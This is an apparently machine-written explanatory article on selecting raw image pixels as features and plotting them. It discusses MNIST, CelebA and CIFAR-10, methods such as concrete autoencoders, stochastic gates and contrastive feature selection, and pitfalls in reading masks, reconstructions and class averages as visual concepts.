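# Plotting selected raw-pixel features as images to see which visual concept they capture

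## What is a raw-pixel feature, and when can a selection of them be read as an image?

A digital image is a grid of small squares called pixels. A computer stores each pixel as one number for brightness if the image is greyscale, or as three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue if it is in colour. Reading the grid row by row turns the image into a list of numbers, which is the form of input many methods in statistics and machine learning take.

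Each entry in the list is a feature, the machine-learning term for one input measurement. A raw-pixel feature is the untransformed brightness, or one colour value, at a fixed position in the image. A label is the correct answer for an image, such as "7" or "wearing glasses", and a classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new images. A concept is a visual property that a person can name, such as a digit's shape, a pair of glasses or a grass background. No single entry in the list is a concept. A pair of glasses in a photograph, for example, takes up many entries, and any one of their values could also come from a dark eyebrow.

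Feature-selection methods keep a few of the inputs and drop the rest. When the inputs are raw pixels, a reader can plot the selected ones at their original positions on the image grid and try to identify which concept they capture.

Much of the work on such pictures uses three public image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including airplane, frog and truck. According to *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, by MMLAB, the Hong Kong laboratory that distributes it, CelebA has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, with 40 yes-or-no labels per photograph.

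### From the list to the grid

*Measure Estimation in the Barycentric Coding Model* (2022) describes an MNIST image as a grid of whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The grid is 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel is a feature, so an image has 784 features. If rows, columns and features are counted from zero, the pixel in row r and column c is feature 28r + c. Dividing a feature's number by 28 gives its row as the whole part and its column as the remainder. For example, feature 406 is 14 times 28 plus 14, so it is in row 14, column 14, next to the centre of the image.

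Two features can be close in the list but far apart on the grid, or the reverse. The pixel directly above feature 406 is feature 378, and the one directly below is 434. Features 391 and 392 are neighbours in the list, but the first is at the right edge of row 13 and the second is at the left edge of row 14. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing from a table of selected feature numbers until someone plots them.

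A colour image has three features at each pixel position, one each for red, green and blue. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, trained networks on CelebA faces of 96 by 96 pixels, which have 9,216 positions and 27,648 features. A method can select the green value at a position and leave out the red and blue, so the number of selected features does not determine the number of selected positions.

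The storage order also matters. Krizhevsky's binary files for CIFAR-10 store all 1,024 red values of an image first, then the green, then the blue, each row by row. Counting from zero, feature 1,500 is the green value in row 14, column 28. Plotting code that assumes each pixel's three colour values are stored together would draw it as the red value in row 15, column 20. A method that treats its input as a plain list works equally well in any order, so this mistake can't be detected from the method's accuracy.

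### Selection and extraction

Selection and extraction are two ways to shorten a list of features from d numbers to p, where p is no larger than d. *Feature Selection and Feature Extraction in Pattern Analysis* (2019) defines selection as keeping a subset of the original d numbers, whereas extraction produces new numbers that need not match any of the originals.

The usual example of extraction is principal component analysis (PCA). *Feature Selection on a Flare Forecasting Testbed* (2021), which separates terms that the literature often uses interchangeably, explains that every new feature in PCA is a weighted sum of all the old ones. For an MNIST digit, a PCA feature has the form w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₇₈₃x₇₈₃, where the x's are the pixels and the w's are fixed weights. The result is one number computed from the whole image, so it has no position of its own on the grid. People do draw the 784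 weights as a 28 by 28 image, but that image shows how the pixels are mixed, with some weight (perhaps close to zero) at every position. Selecting feature 406, by contrast, keeps the original brightness at row 14, column 14, which can be plotted at that same position. The survey *Feature Selection* (2016) reports that, for data of all kinds, selection preserves the physical meaning of the inputs while extraction loses it.

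Selecting raw pixels keeps the features legible but can make them less effective. Bolón-Canedo, Remeseiro and Cancela, in *Feature Selection for Big Visual Data*, note that image analysis favors extraction, which combines the original features into new ones, because the results are usually more compact and better at telling classes apart. They expect selection to become more important as people ask for results they can interpret. Abid, Balin and Zou (2019), in *Concrete Autoencoders for Differentiable Feature Selection and Reconstruction*, treat the performance of PCA and similar methods as an upper bound for their own selection method, since a method that can mix pixels has more freedom than one that can only pick them. Selection also reduces the number of measurements needed, since 20 selected pixels require recording only those 20, while 20 PCA features still require all 784.

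### Masks and maps

A selection mask is an array in the shape of the image that marks which pixels a method chose, usually with a 1 for each chosen pixel and a 0 for each of the others. Imrie, Norcliffe and colleagues (2022), in *Composite Feature Selection Using Deep Ensembles*, the paper that introduced a method called CompFS, use such a mask m to build a reduced image:

m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x̂

Here x is the original image, x̂ holds filler values, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The result keeps the original pixel where the mask is 1 and uses the filler where it is 0. The filler is typically zero or the pixel's average over the dataset. Zero is black in MNIST, so with zero as the filler, a dropped pixel looks just like a kept pixel with no ink on it. Plotting the mask itself avoids this confusion. Abid and colleagues show both the mask, as 20 white squares on an otherwise dark grid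 of 784, and a set of digits with only those 20 pixels visible.

An importance map gives every pixel a score instead of a yes or no. The best-known kind is the saliency map, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes as the gradient of a classifier's score for the predicted class with respect to each input pixel. The gradient is large where a small change in brightness would change the score a lot. Radhakrishnan and colleagues computed a different kind of map for a network they had trained to detect glasses in CelebA photographs, and the high-scoring pixels trace out a pair of glasses. Applying a cut-off turns any importance map into a mask. In another experiment, the same researchers kept the top 2% of such a map, which left 553 of the 27,648 values. They chose that percentage, and a different one would have produced a thinner or thicker shape.

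Masks and maps can each describe a whole dataset or a single image. Global selection picks one set of positions and uses it for every image. Abid and colleagues define the task as finding a subset of k positions, out of d, from which a second function can rebuild the full image with the least average error. Per-image selection picks a new set of pixels for each image, so 10,000 test digits produce 10,000 masks. This is risky because the choice of pixels can itself pass information to the classifier.

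### Why a position has to mean something

In a table of hospital patients, the age column means the same thing in every row, but a pixel column may not. Feature 406 is always the brightness at row 14, column 14, but what appears there depends on where the photographer or scanner placed the subject. A global mask selects the same pixels in every image, so it can be read as a picture only if each position shows roughly the same part of the subject from one image to the next.

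Researchers who test selection methods on MNIST know this and defend their choice of data. Abid and colleagues argue that it makes sense to treat each of the 784 pixels as a separate feature because the objects in MNIST images are centred. Imrie and colleagues are more guarded, writing that fixed pixel locations typically have no specific meaning, but that each MNIST pixel can "(somewhat) meaningfully" count as a feature because the digits are centred and scaled.

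The makers of MNIST centred the digits deliberately. According to the reconstruction in *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019), they shrank each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box and then placed it in the 28 by 28 frame by its centre of gravity. One digit can therefore cover at most 400 of the 784 positions, and most of the outer border stays black in nearly every image. Yadav and Bottou also found a rounding error that leaves the average digit half a pixel off the true centre. The shift is too small for a person to notice, but it changes the values at fixed positions enough that classifiers trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test images, which share the error.

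A larger shift can stop a pixel from telling two digits apart. Suppose a handwritten "1" is a vertical stroke two pixels wide, in columns 13 and 14. Feature 406 lies on the stroke and is bright, while in a "0" with an open middle it lies in the hole and is dark. If the "1" moves three columns to the right, its ink in row 14 falls on features 408 and 409, and feature 406 is as dark as it was in the "0", although a person still sees a "1". If the images in a collection shift sideways at random by up to three columns in either direction, with all seven positions equally likely, feature 406 lies on the stroke in only two of the seven cases.

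For a test of small networks on the digits 1 and 7, *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) reports randomly shifting the images to make the task harder. A selection method would still return its 20 pixels from such data, and they might form a neat cluster in the middle of the frame. But the cluster would reflect where digits tend to land, so a reader would be wrong to see a stroke or a loop in it.

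Real datasets meet the condition to different degrees:

- **CelebA** comes in an aligned version, which uses two landmarks at the eyes, according to *The GAN that Warped* (2018). Glasses should therefore fall on nearly the same pixels in most photographs. Chins and neckties will vary more, since faces differ in length and MMLAB itself points to large variations in pose. *Face Completion with Semantic Knowledge and Collaborative Adversarial Learning* (2018) describes a decision to skip the alignment, on the ground that it spares a model much of the work of learning where the eyes and other parts of a face are.
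- **COIL-20**, another collection that Abid and colleagues use, has 20 objects photographed from 72 angles each, five degrees apart. The objects are centred, but a given pixel can show the front of an object in one image and its back in another.
- **CIFAR-10** is the weakest case of these, because its animals and vehicles appear at many sizes and angles. At best a position there reflects a tendency, such as sky near the top.

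Experimenters can get around the problem by planting a concept, which means adding their own pattern to the images. Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a 7-by-8-pixel star to the upper left corner of photographs of planes and trucks. The star always covers the same pixels, even though the vehicles do not line up from one photograph to the next.

### Where the pixels lie and what they carry

If the faces are well aligned and the chosen pixels fall on the eyes, the picture shows where those pixels are but not what property of the image they capture. That property could be the colour of the iris, the frame of a pair of glasses, or wrinkled skin.

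*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a network that estimates age. Importance maps for three portraits all marked the region around the eyes. The researchers then examined which inner units of the network had contributed, and which other images those units respond to. They traced the youngest estimate (3 to 7 years) to large irises and round eyes, the middle one (25 to 32) to the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows, and the oldest (over 60) to heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs. The maps alone do not show these differences. In a second example, the map for a woodpecker, the northern flicker, highlights a black eye and a red stripe on the head but does not show whether the network relied on colour or shape.

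*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between "where" and "what", and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) adds that people guess the "what", which can give them a false idea of what a model uses. All of this work concerns importance maps for single images. A global mask leaves at least as much to guess, because it contains positions but no brightness values. Feature 406, for example, helps to recognise a "1" because there is ink on it and a "0" because there is none, but the mask marks it with the same white square in both cases.

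A mask also doesn't show how the chosen pixels work together. Imrie and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the label is 1 if x₁x₂ exceeds 0.30 or x₃x₄ exceeds 0.30. A perfect selection method returns features 1, 2, 3 and 4, but it would return the same four if the rule had paired 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. CompFS is meant to recover the pairs as well. Such dependence is common in images. A pen stroke, for example, is a run of bright pixels with dark ones on either side, and no single pixel in the run is a stroke. In *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, Tan, Liu and Lin (2026) criticise methods that look for a few strong inputs, because single inputs often have weak effects and act jointly.

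If the faces are aligned, a plot of the selected pixels can by itself support the claim that they lie where people wear glasses. The claim that the method has found glasses also needs evidence about the values at those positions, for example from a planted pattern or from an experiment that changes the pixels and measures the effect on the classifier's output.

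## How are the pixels chosen, and how is the choice drawn?

There are about 2.5 × 10³⁹ ways to pick 20 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, so no method can try them all. Many recent methods instead train a neural network to help choose the pixels. A neural network is a chain of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's error. These methods also give each pixel its own adjustable number, train it along with the weights, and finally convert it to a yes or no that decides whether the pixel is selected.

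The error that training reduces determines which task the selected pixels suit. For example, pixels that let a network reconstruct a whole digit may not be the best ones for telling a 3 from an 8. The image also depends on plotting choices, and some common plots show a recognisable digit that did not come from the selection.

### The concrete autoencoder

The 20-pixel MNIST mask described earlier comes from the concrete autoencoder, the method of Abid and colleagues. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. In this version, the few numbers have to be original pixels. The method looks for a set S of k pixels and a decoder f, the part that rebuilds the image, that together minimise

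E[ ‖f(x_S) − x‖₂ ]

Here x is an image, x_S holds its values at the pixels in S, and E is the average over images. The double bars denote the square root of the summed squared errors over all pixels. The objective doesn't use labels, so it favours pixels that help reconstruct the rest of the image, whether or not they help identify the digit.

Training in small steps doesn't work directly on a yes-or-no choice, so the concrete autoencoder uses weighted mixtures of pixels until the end. It has k selector nodes, one for each pixel wanted, and every node holds a positive score α for each of the d pixels. A training step goes as follows:

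1. For every pixel j, the node draws a random number g_j from the Gumbel distribution, where nearly nine in ten draws fall between −1 and 3.
2. It gives pixel j the weight m_j = exp((log α_j + g_j)/T) / Σᵢ exp((log α_i + g_i)/T), where T is a setting called the temperature.
3. It passes the weighted sum of all pixels, Σⱼ m_j x_j, to the decoder.
4. The decoder rebuilds the image, and the computer adjusts both the decoder and the scores to reduce the error.

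The weights of a node always add up to 1. Suppose there are only three pixels, with scores of 1, 2 and 7, and leave out the noise. The temperature then decides how evenly the node spreads its weight:

| Temperature | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.304 | 0.326 | 0.370 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
| 0.1 | under 0.000001 | 0.000004 | 0.999996 |

With the noise added back, the third pixel doesn't always get the most weight. As the temperature approaches zero, the node puts all its weight on a single pixel in each draw, and that pixel is the third one in seven draws out of ten. The other two are selected in the remaining draws, and their scores can rise if using them reduces the error.

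Abid and colleagues lower the temperature from 10 to 0.01 by the rule T(b) = 10 × (0.01/10)^(b/B), where b is the number of passes through the training images (epochs) so far and B is the total number. Halfway through, the temperature is about 0.32. They compared this schedule with three others on MNIST. At a constant high temperature, the nodes never settled on single pixels and the error stayed large. At a constant low temperature, they settled immediately on poor pixels. A sudden drop also gave a higher error than the gradual decline. Training stops once the nodes' largest weights average more than 0.99. Each node then keeps only its highest-scoring pixel (the argmax).

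This last step discards the differences between a node's scores, which would matter to someone reading the mask. A node with scores of 1, 2 and 7 produces one white square, and so does a node with scores of 3.3, 3.3 and 3.4. Two nodes can also select the same pixel, as Atashgahi, Sokar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quick and Robust Feature Selection*. A mask from 20 nodes can therefore have fewer than 20 squares.

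The concrete autoencoder also has a version that uses labels, which replaces the decoder with a classifier and is trained to reduce classification error. When Abid and colleagues rebuilt digits from 20 pixels chosen this way, the results were generally worse than with pixels chosen for rebuilding. So even with the same data and selector, one mask can show which pixels help classify digits and another can show which pixels help rebuild them.

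### Stochastic gates

*Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) describes a method that puts an adjustable gate on every pixel and trains a network to predict labels from what comes through. The gate for pixel d is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the pixel's value:

z_d = max(0, min(1, μ_d + ε_d))

The method learns μ_d and draws ε_d afresh at each step from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the sum falls below 0, the gate is closed. If it exceeds 1, the gate is fully open. Training minimises

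prediction error + λ Σ_d Φ(μ_d/σ)

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below a. Φ(μ_d/σ) works out as the probability that the gate is at least partly open, so the sum is the expected number of open gates, and λ is the price of each one.

Every gate starts at μ = 0.5, with σ = 0.5. Since Φ(1) = 0.84, it is closed in 16% of draws, fully open in another 16%, and partly open in the other 68%. Across the 784 pixels of MNIST, about 660 gates are expected to be at least partly open. *Differentiable Unsupervised Feature Selection based on a Gated Laplacian* (2020) uses the same gates to select features without labels. It calls this starting state "fair" and gives μ = −1 as an example of a closed gate. With σ = 0.5, that gate opens in about 2% of draws, because Φ(−2) = 0.02.

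The slope of the penalty helps explain how training reduces 660 open gates to a handful. At the starting value, the penalty rises by 0.48λ per unit of μ, so a gate moves towards closing unless raising μ reduces the prediction error at a faster rate. At μ = 1.5, the slope is only 0.009λ, so the penalty barely pushes the gate towards closing. The noise also allows closed gates to reopen. In a version without noise, a gate that reached zero early in training stayed there, because small changes to μ no longer affected the error. With noise, the gate of one relevant feature in an artificial dataset reopened after about 4,000 epochs.

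After training, the method drops the noise and sets each gate to max(0, min(1, μ_d)). *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* reports that the gates all ended at 0 or 1 on artificial data. For data with a weak signal, it recommends stopping early and applying a cut-off such as 0.5. The user controls the number of pixels only indirectly, through λ. For telling 3s from 8s in MNIST, the researchers tuned λ until about six pixels remained, and the network classified 92.4% of test images correctly.

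Such gates are still used outside image analysis. *GRAFT* (2026), a method for predicting survival times, uses them with the same penalty. It applies one set of gate values to all patients in a training batch, so the mask describes the population rather than individual patients.

### The lasso and selection in rounds

The lasso is an older method for linear models, which predict the label from a single weighted sum of the inputs. It minimises the average squared error plus λ Σ_d |θ_d|, where θ_d is the weight on pixel d. For a single pixel with error (θ − b)² plus a constant, the best weight without a penalty is b. If λ is 0.4, the lasso sets the weight to zero when b is between −0.2 and 0.2, and otherwise moves it 0.2 closer to zero. It therefore selects pixels by dropping those with small weights, such as 0.15, but it also shrinks the weights it keeps, for example from 1 to 0.8. Stochastic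 gates largely avoid this shrinkage because their penalty flattens out for open gates.

The same penalty works less well in neural networks. According to *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates*, training in small steps leaves many small weights instead of exact zeros, so someone has to choose a cut-off. Lemhadri, Ruan and Tibshirani introduced LassoNet in 2021 to try to bring the lasso's selection to neural networks. *Sequential Attention for Feature Selection* (Yasuda, Bateni and colleagues, 2022) lists it with the group-lasso methods, which remove a whole input at once by penalising all the weights leading out of it together.

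The researchers' own method, Sequential Attention, selects pixels in rounds. The pixels chosen so far enter the network at full strength. The others are scaled down by multipliers that add up to 1 and are adjusted during training. The pixel with the largest multiplier then joins the selection. This makes the method less likely to pick near-copies. If feature 406 is already selected, its neighbour 407 adds little, and a pixel elsewhere will probably get a larger multiplier. To save time, the researchers divide a single training run into k parts and select one pixel in each.

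### What each kind of picture adds

All of these methods produce a list of pixel positions, sometimes with a score for each. The simplest way to draw the result is a binary mask, which marks those positions on the image grid. Masks make it easy to compare where several methods put their pixels and how far apart. Yasuda and colleagues drew the 50 MNIST pixels that Sequential Attention selected next to the 50 from each competing method, including the concrete autoencoder and the group lasso. They call these plots a "basic sanity check". They treat tight clusters as an informal sign of redundancy, since neighbouring pixels tend to carry the same information. They also note that the centre of an MNIST image is more informative than its edges, but neither observation identifies a visual concept.

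An experiment supports this reading of clusters. Yasuda and colleagues used Sequential Attention to select 64 pixels in several runs, adding one pixel per round in one run, two in another, and so on up to all 64 at once. As the number added per round increased, the selected pixels clumped together more in the plots, and accuracy on test images fell from 96.3% to 93.2%. In the 50-pixel comparison, accuracy ranged from 90.9% for the concrete autoencoder, which selects without labels, to 95.9% for Sequential LASSO, a close relative of Sequential Attention that selected a very similar set of pixels. Sequential Attention reached 95.6%. The same kind of network reached 95.3% with all 784 pixels, so using only 50 well-spread pixels did not reduce accuracy.

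Abid and colleagues also draw a mask that includes some of the discarded scores. For each of the 20 selector nodes, they give the three highest-scoring pixels the same colour. These pixels are usually close together. When the training data contained only the digit 1, the groups tended to be vertical, and the researchers suggest that such groups can reveal the direction of the pen stroke. That seems reasonable for a single digit, because ink at one point of an upright stroke predicts ink above and below it. The groups also show that similar pixels were often available to a node, so the exact position of a white square is less meaningful.

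An importance map for stochastic gates can show the final gate values, including any between 0 and 1. A pixel with a gate of 0.5 isn't necessarily half as important as one with a gate of 1, because the network can double the weight on that pixel and get the same result. QuickSelection, the method of Atashgahi and colleagues, trains an autoencoder with few connections to rebuild images from noisy copies, then scores each pixel by the sum of the absolute weights on its outgoing connections. Both scores are calculated from values inside a network, whereas the map of glasses from Radhakrishnan and colleagues measures how much the output changes with each pixel.

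Some plots lay the chosen pixels over an example image. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* shows them as dark squares on top of sample 3s and 8s. The overlay shows which part of a digit each pixel covers, but the digit's outline comes from the sample image, not from the selected pixels. The dark squares combine the selections from 20 training runs, which sometimes differ, so the plot can contain more pixels than any one network used.

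Another common picture keeps the original brightness at the chosen pixels and blanks out the rest. In *Deep Feature Selection Using a Novel Complementary Feature Mask*, Liao, Rivoir and colleagues (2022) combine in one figure a coloured score map, the mask of the top 50 pixels, a row of sample images, and the same images with only those 50 pixels visible. They did this for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format. They write that the digits remain recognisable. This is possible because of the brightness values, which come from the sample image, not the selection. The complete digit also appears directly above its reduced version, so readers already know which digit it is.

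### Reconstructions

Abid and colleagues' figure with the 20-pixel mask and the reduced digits also shows the complete images that the decoder rebuilt from the 20 values. Most of the rebuilt images show the correct digit, and some details of style survive, such as the swirl in a 2. Two rows of digits come from the training data and three from test data, so the decoder cannot have memorised the images in the three test rows.

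The decoder adds information about handwriting that is not in the 20 selected pixels. Even a simple linear decoder has 20 × 784 = 15,680 weights, which record how brightness at each of the 20 positions went together with brightness everywhere else in the training images. If all 20 values are zero, the decoder still outputs a full image. The swirl is therefore evidence about both the pixels and the decoder. The 20 values must differ between a 2 with a swirl and one without, but the decoder supplies the shape of the swirl.

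One way to separate the effect of the pixels from that of the decoder is to keep the same type of decoder and change only the pixels. Abid and colleagues did this by fitting a linear decoder to 50 pixels from each of several selection methods. On MNIST test images, the mean squared error was 0.026 for the concrete autoencoder, 0.033 for the next best selection method and 0.070 for the worst. These differences come from the choice of pixels. A single gallery of rebuilt digits can't show them because it doesn't include results from another selection method.

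### Class averages

Atashgahi and colleagues use another picture to argue that QuickSelection finds relevant pixels. They take the 50 pixels it selected on MNIST and, for each of the ten digits, average each pixel's value over all images of that digit. They write that the resulting shapes resemble the actual digits. A further figure shows the averages after 1, 10 and 100 epochs of training. They observe that the shapes become more like the digits over time, and conclude that the method finds the most relevant features for all classes.

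The conclusion doesn't follow from the figure. Each panel shows m ⊙ x̄_c, where m is the mask and x̄_c is the average image of digit c. The mask is the same in all ten panels, and QuickSelection chose it without using labels. The panels differ only because the averages differ, and the researchers computed those afterwards using the labels.

Almost any mask that covers the centre would give a similar result. For example, a regular grid of 49 pixels (7 by 7, spaced three apart) could be laid over the 20 by 20 box that contains the digits, without any training. On this grid, the average 0 would still appear as a ring of bright points around a dark middle, and the average 1 as a bright column.

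The change during training is equally simple to explain. QuickSelection's scores start out random and become strongest in the centre within about ten epochs, so later masks cover more of the area where the digits are. Atashgahi and colleagues also tested the 50 pixels with a separate classifier, which reached 93.8% accuracy with the pixels chosen after 10 epochs and 93.5% with those chosen after 100, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Even if the shapes improved between those two points, the pixels did not become more useful for classification. The accuracy of about 94% is good evidence that QuickSelection finds informative pixels. The class averages add little to that evidence unless someone also draws them through a grid or through randomly chosen central pixels for comparison.

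### Number of pixels, threshold and colours

The number of pixels alone can determine whether a reader sees a shape. If 20 pixels are spread evenly over the 20 by 20 box, they are about 4.5 positions apart, and a pen stroke two or three pixels wide can pass between them. With 50 pixels the spacing is about 2.8, and most strokes will touch several. A plot of 50 pixels with their original brightness will therefore look more like a digit than a plot of 20, even if the method that chose the 50 captured digits no better.

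Changing the number of selected pixels also affects the methods differently. QuickSelection and the method of Liao and colleagues rank all the pixels once, so their top 20 are always part of their top 50. The concrete autoencoder needs a new training run for each number, and the 20 pixels it selects in one run may not all be among the 50 it selects in another. A reader who sees only one of these masks can't tell how much of the pattern would remain with a different number of pixels.

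Thresholds have a similar effect on scores that lie close together. With a cut-off of 0.5, a gate of 0.51 becomes a white square and a gate of 0.49 becomes background, although the difference may only reflect when training stopped. Plotting all the scores in descending order shows whether the cut-off falls at a real gap. For a mask of fifty pixels, the curve would drop steeply after the fiftieth. If it declines smoothly instead, the outline of the shape depends on where the person making the plot set the cut-off.

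Colour scales can exaggerate differences between scores. Liao and colleagues rescale their scores to run from 0 to 1 before plotting, with blue for the lowest and red for the highest. The original scores add up to 1 over 784 pixels, so they average about 0.0013. The researchers report that the scores are all nearly equal before training. If they ranged only from 0.00127 to 0.00129, the rescaled map would still run from full blue to full red, and a reader could mistake random variation for a pattern. Adding a colour bar in the original units or using one scale for all the maps in a comparison prevents this.

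### Why to draw the variance map first

Any reasonable method will avoid the border pixels of MNIST images, which carry almost no information, so a cluster of selected pixels in the middle is easy to obtain. A map of pixel variance is therefore the first thing to compare a selection with. It shows the average squared difference between each pixel's brightness and that pixel's mean brightness over all images, and it requires no labels or training. Filter methods, the simplest selection methods, usually use a statistic to rank each feature on its own, and Abid and colleagues mention variance as an example.

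If every pixel were either black (0) or white (1), a pixel with ink in a fraction p of the images would have variance p(1 − p). The variance is 0.25 if the pixel has ink in half of the images, 0.09 if it has ink in one in ten, and 0 if it never has ink. The variance map is therefore dark at the border and bright where digits differ from one another. Many published masks and score maps show roughly the same pattern.

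Selection is more closely connected to pixel variance in methods that minimise reconstruction error. A decoder given no pixels does best by outputting the average image, and its expected squared error is the sum of all the pixel variances. Keeping a pixel removes its own variance from this sum, plus any variance in the other pixels that it predicts. High variance therefore counts in a pixel's favour, whatever the images depict.

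A reconstruction method should still not return the same mask as a variance ranking. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.9, and a third pixel, uncorrelated with both, has a variance of 0.09. If the decoder is linear, keeping the first pixel removes 0.25 of squared error for itself and 0.81 × 0.25 ≈ 0.20 for its neighbour. Adding the neighbour would then remove only another 0.05, while adding the third pixel would remove 0.09. A reconstruction method should therefore choose the first and third pixels, whereas a variance ranking chooses the two neighbours. Drawing the two masks side by side, with the same number of pixels and the same colours, shows where they differ, and only those differences need an explanation based on the method.

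The number of shared pixels also measures the overlap. Two unrelated sets of 50 pixels out of 784 share about three on average. If both sets lie within the central 400 pixels, the average rises to about six, so a modest overlap may mean only that both methods avoid the border.

QuickSelection shows why the comparison is useful even for methods that do not rely on variance. Atashgahi and colleagues rescale the MNIST pixels to equal variance before training, so the bright centre of their score map can't be a direct copy of the variance map. They point out that the score map resembles the MNIST data, where most digits appear in the middle. But a variance map of the original images has the same broad pattern, so the resemblance shows at most that the method found the area where digits vary.

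When a method has a narrower purpose, its selected pixels should be compared with a map specific to that purpose. For pixels selected to separate 3s from 8s, that map is the difference between the average 3 and the average 8, which should be largest where the strokes on the left close the loops of the 8. Contrastive methods select pixels that vary in one set of images but not in a background set, so the map is the difference between the two sets' variance maps.

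## Does the picture show the concept when a method was built to isolate one?

In plain MNIST images, the digit is almost the only thing that varies, so a selection method has little chance to pick pixels that belong to something else. A stricter test uses images that combine two or more known sources of variation, such as a digit and a textured background, and requires the method to select the pixels of only one. Experimenters who build such images know where the right pixels are, so they can score the selection as well as look at it.

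### A digit under grass

*Feature Selection in the Contrastive Analysis Setting* (Weinberger, Covert and Lee, 2023) starts from two sets of unlabelled images, a target set and a background set. Both vary in an uninteresting way, but the target set also varies in an interesting way. The paper's method, contrastive feature selection (CFS), picks pixels that capture the variation found only in the target set.

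Their image test uses a dataset called Grassy MNIST. Each target image is an MNIST digit with a random patch of a grass photograph superimposed on it, and the grass has twice the digit's amplitude. The background images are other patches of grass with no digit. CFS has 48,000 images of each kind to train on, and it works in two stages:

1. An autoencoder trains on the background images only. Its encoder g compresses each image to 20 numbers, from which a decoder rebuilds the grass.
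2. The encoder's weights are then fixed, and training switches to the target images. Every pixel gets a stochastic gate, and a new network f has to rebuild the whole image from the 20 numbers and whatever passes the gates.

The second stage minimises

E[ ‖f(g(x), x ⊙ G) − x‖² ] + λ Σ_d Φ(μ_d/σ)

where G holds the gate values and the last term is the usual price on open gates. A pixel is worth its price only if it improves the reconstruction beyond what the 20 numbers already allow. A corner pixel contains nothing but grass, which g already summarises. A central pixel often contains ink, which g never learned to encode.

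Keeping the encoder fixed matters because an encoder also trained on target images could learn to encode the digits, leaving less for the selected pixels to add. Weinberger and colleagues tested this with a joint version that trains everything at once. A third version also trains everything at once but prevents the target images from changing the encoder.

They support the design with a calculation in information theory. Let x be the image, s the digit, z the grass and a whatever a method keeps. H(x) is the total information in the image, and I(a; s) is the information that a gives about s. For a method that sees only the target images, and under mild assumptions,

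I(a; s) ≥ I(a; x) − H(x) + I(x; s)
I(a; z) ≥ I(a; x) − H(x) + I(x; z)

Suppose an image holds 10 bits, 8 from the grass and 2 from the digit, and the method keeps 8 of them. At least 6 of those bits must then be about the grass, while the guaranteed minimum for the digit is 0. With a background summary b, the bound becomes, apart from a small error term,

I(a; s) ≥ I(a; x | b) + I(b; x | s) − H(z)

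If b captures all 8 bits of grass, the last two terms cancel, and everything the selected pixels add to b is about the digit. If b captures only 6 bits, up to 2 of the added bits may still be about grass. The calculation assumes that digit and grass are nearly independent, which holds here because the grass patches are random. Training actually minimises squared error, so Weinberger and colleagues offer the theory as a way to understand the method, not an exact description of it.

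They then had CFS and four other methods select 20 pixels each:

| Method | What it was trained to do | Where its 20 pixels fell |
|---|---|---|
| CFS | Rebuild target images, given the grass summary | Around the centre |
| Concrete autoencoder | Rebuild target images | Far from the centre, where no digit ever appears |
| Gated Laplacian | Keep pixels that vary smoothly across similar target images | Clustered in part of the digit area |
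| Stochastic gates | Tell target from background images | Clustered in part of the digit area |
| LassoNet | Tell target from background images | Partly outside the digit area, partly clustered within it |

The concrete autoencoder fails because it selects pixels to minimize reconstruction error. Grass covers all 784 positions and varies more than the ink, so pixels spread over the whole frame reduce that error most.

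To back up the picture, Weinberger and colleagues trained random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) to identify the digit from the selected pixels alone. On held-out images, the two-stage version of CFS outperformed all four competitors, and the protected-encoder version did almost as well. CFS still performed best when they made the grass stronger or weaker, and the size of the grass summary made little difference.

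The joint version's pixels also gathered around the centre, but they were less useful for identifying digits and did not always beat the competitors' pixels. The accuracy test was necessary because all three versions of CFS would have seemed successful from the masks alone. The masks showed the difference only when Weinberger and colleagues replaced the gates with the concrete autoencoder's selector, which spread the joint version's pixels away from the centre.

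Even the best mask shows only where the digits are, because twenty pixels near the middle do not form a 3 or an 8. A much simpler procedure might have found a similar area. If superimposing means adding brightness values, the variance of a target pixel is the digit's variance plus the grass's variance. Subtracting the background set's variance map then leaves roughly the variance map of plain MNIST, which is bright in the centre. None of the four competitors subtracts the background variance this way. The result is good evidence that CFS ignored the grass, but it doesn't show whether the neural networks were needed for that.

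Later papers also test on data where the answer is known in advance, but they don't always plot the selected pixels. *Contrastive Dimension Reduction* (2025) tests six methods on 5,000 images of 0s and 1s over grass, and all six separate the two digits reasonably well. However, these methods extract new features, so there are no selected pixels to plot. *Contrastive CUR* (2025) does select original features, but it compares its method with CFS on simulated data, counting how many of the known target-specific features each method ranks near the top.

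### Detecting a digit and telling digits apart

Stochastic gates and LassoNet used the same two sets of images as CFS, but treated "target" and "background" as labels to predict. This task only requires detecting that some digit is present, so the pixels that are good for it aren't necessarily the digit's pixels.

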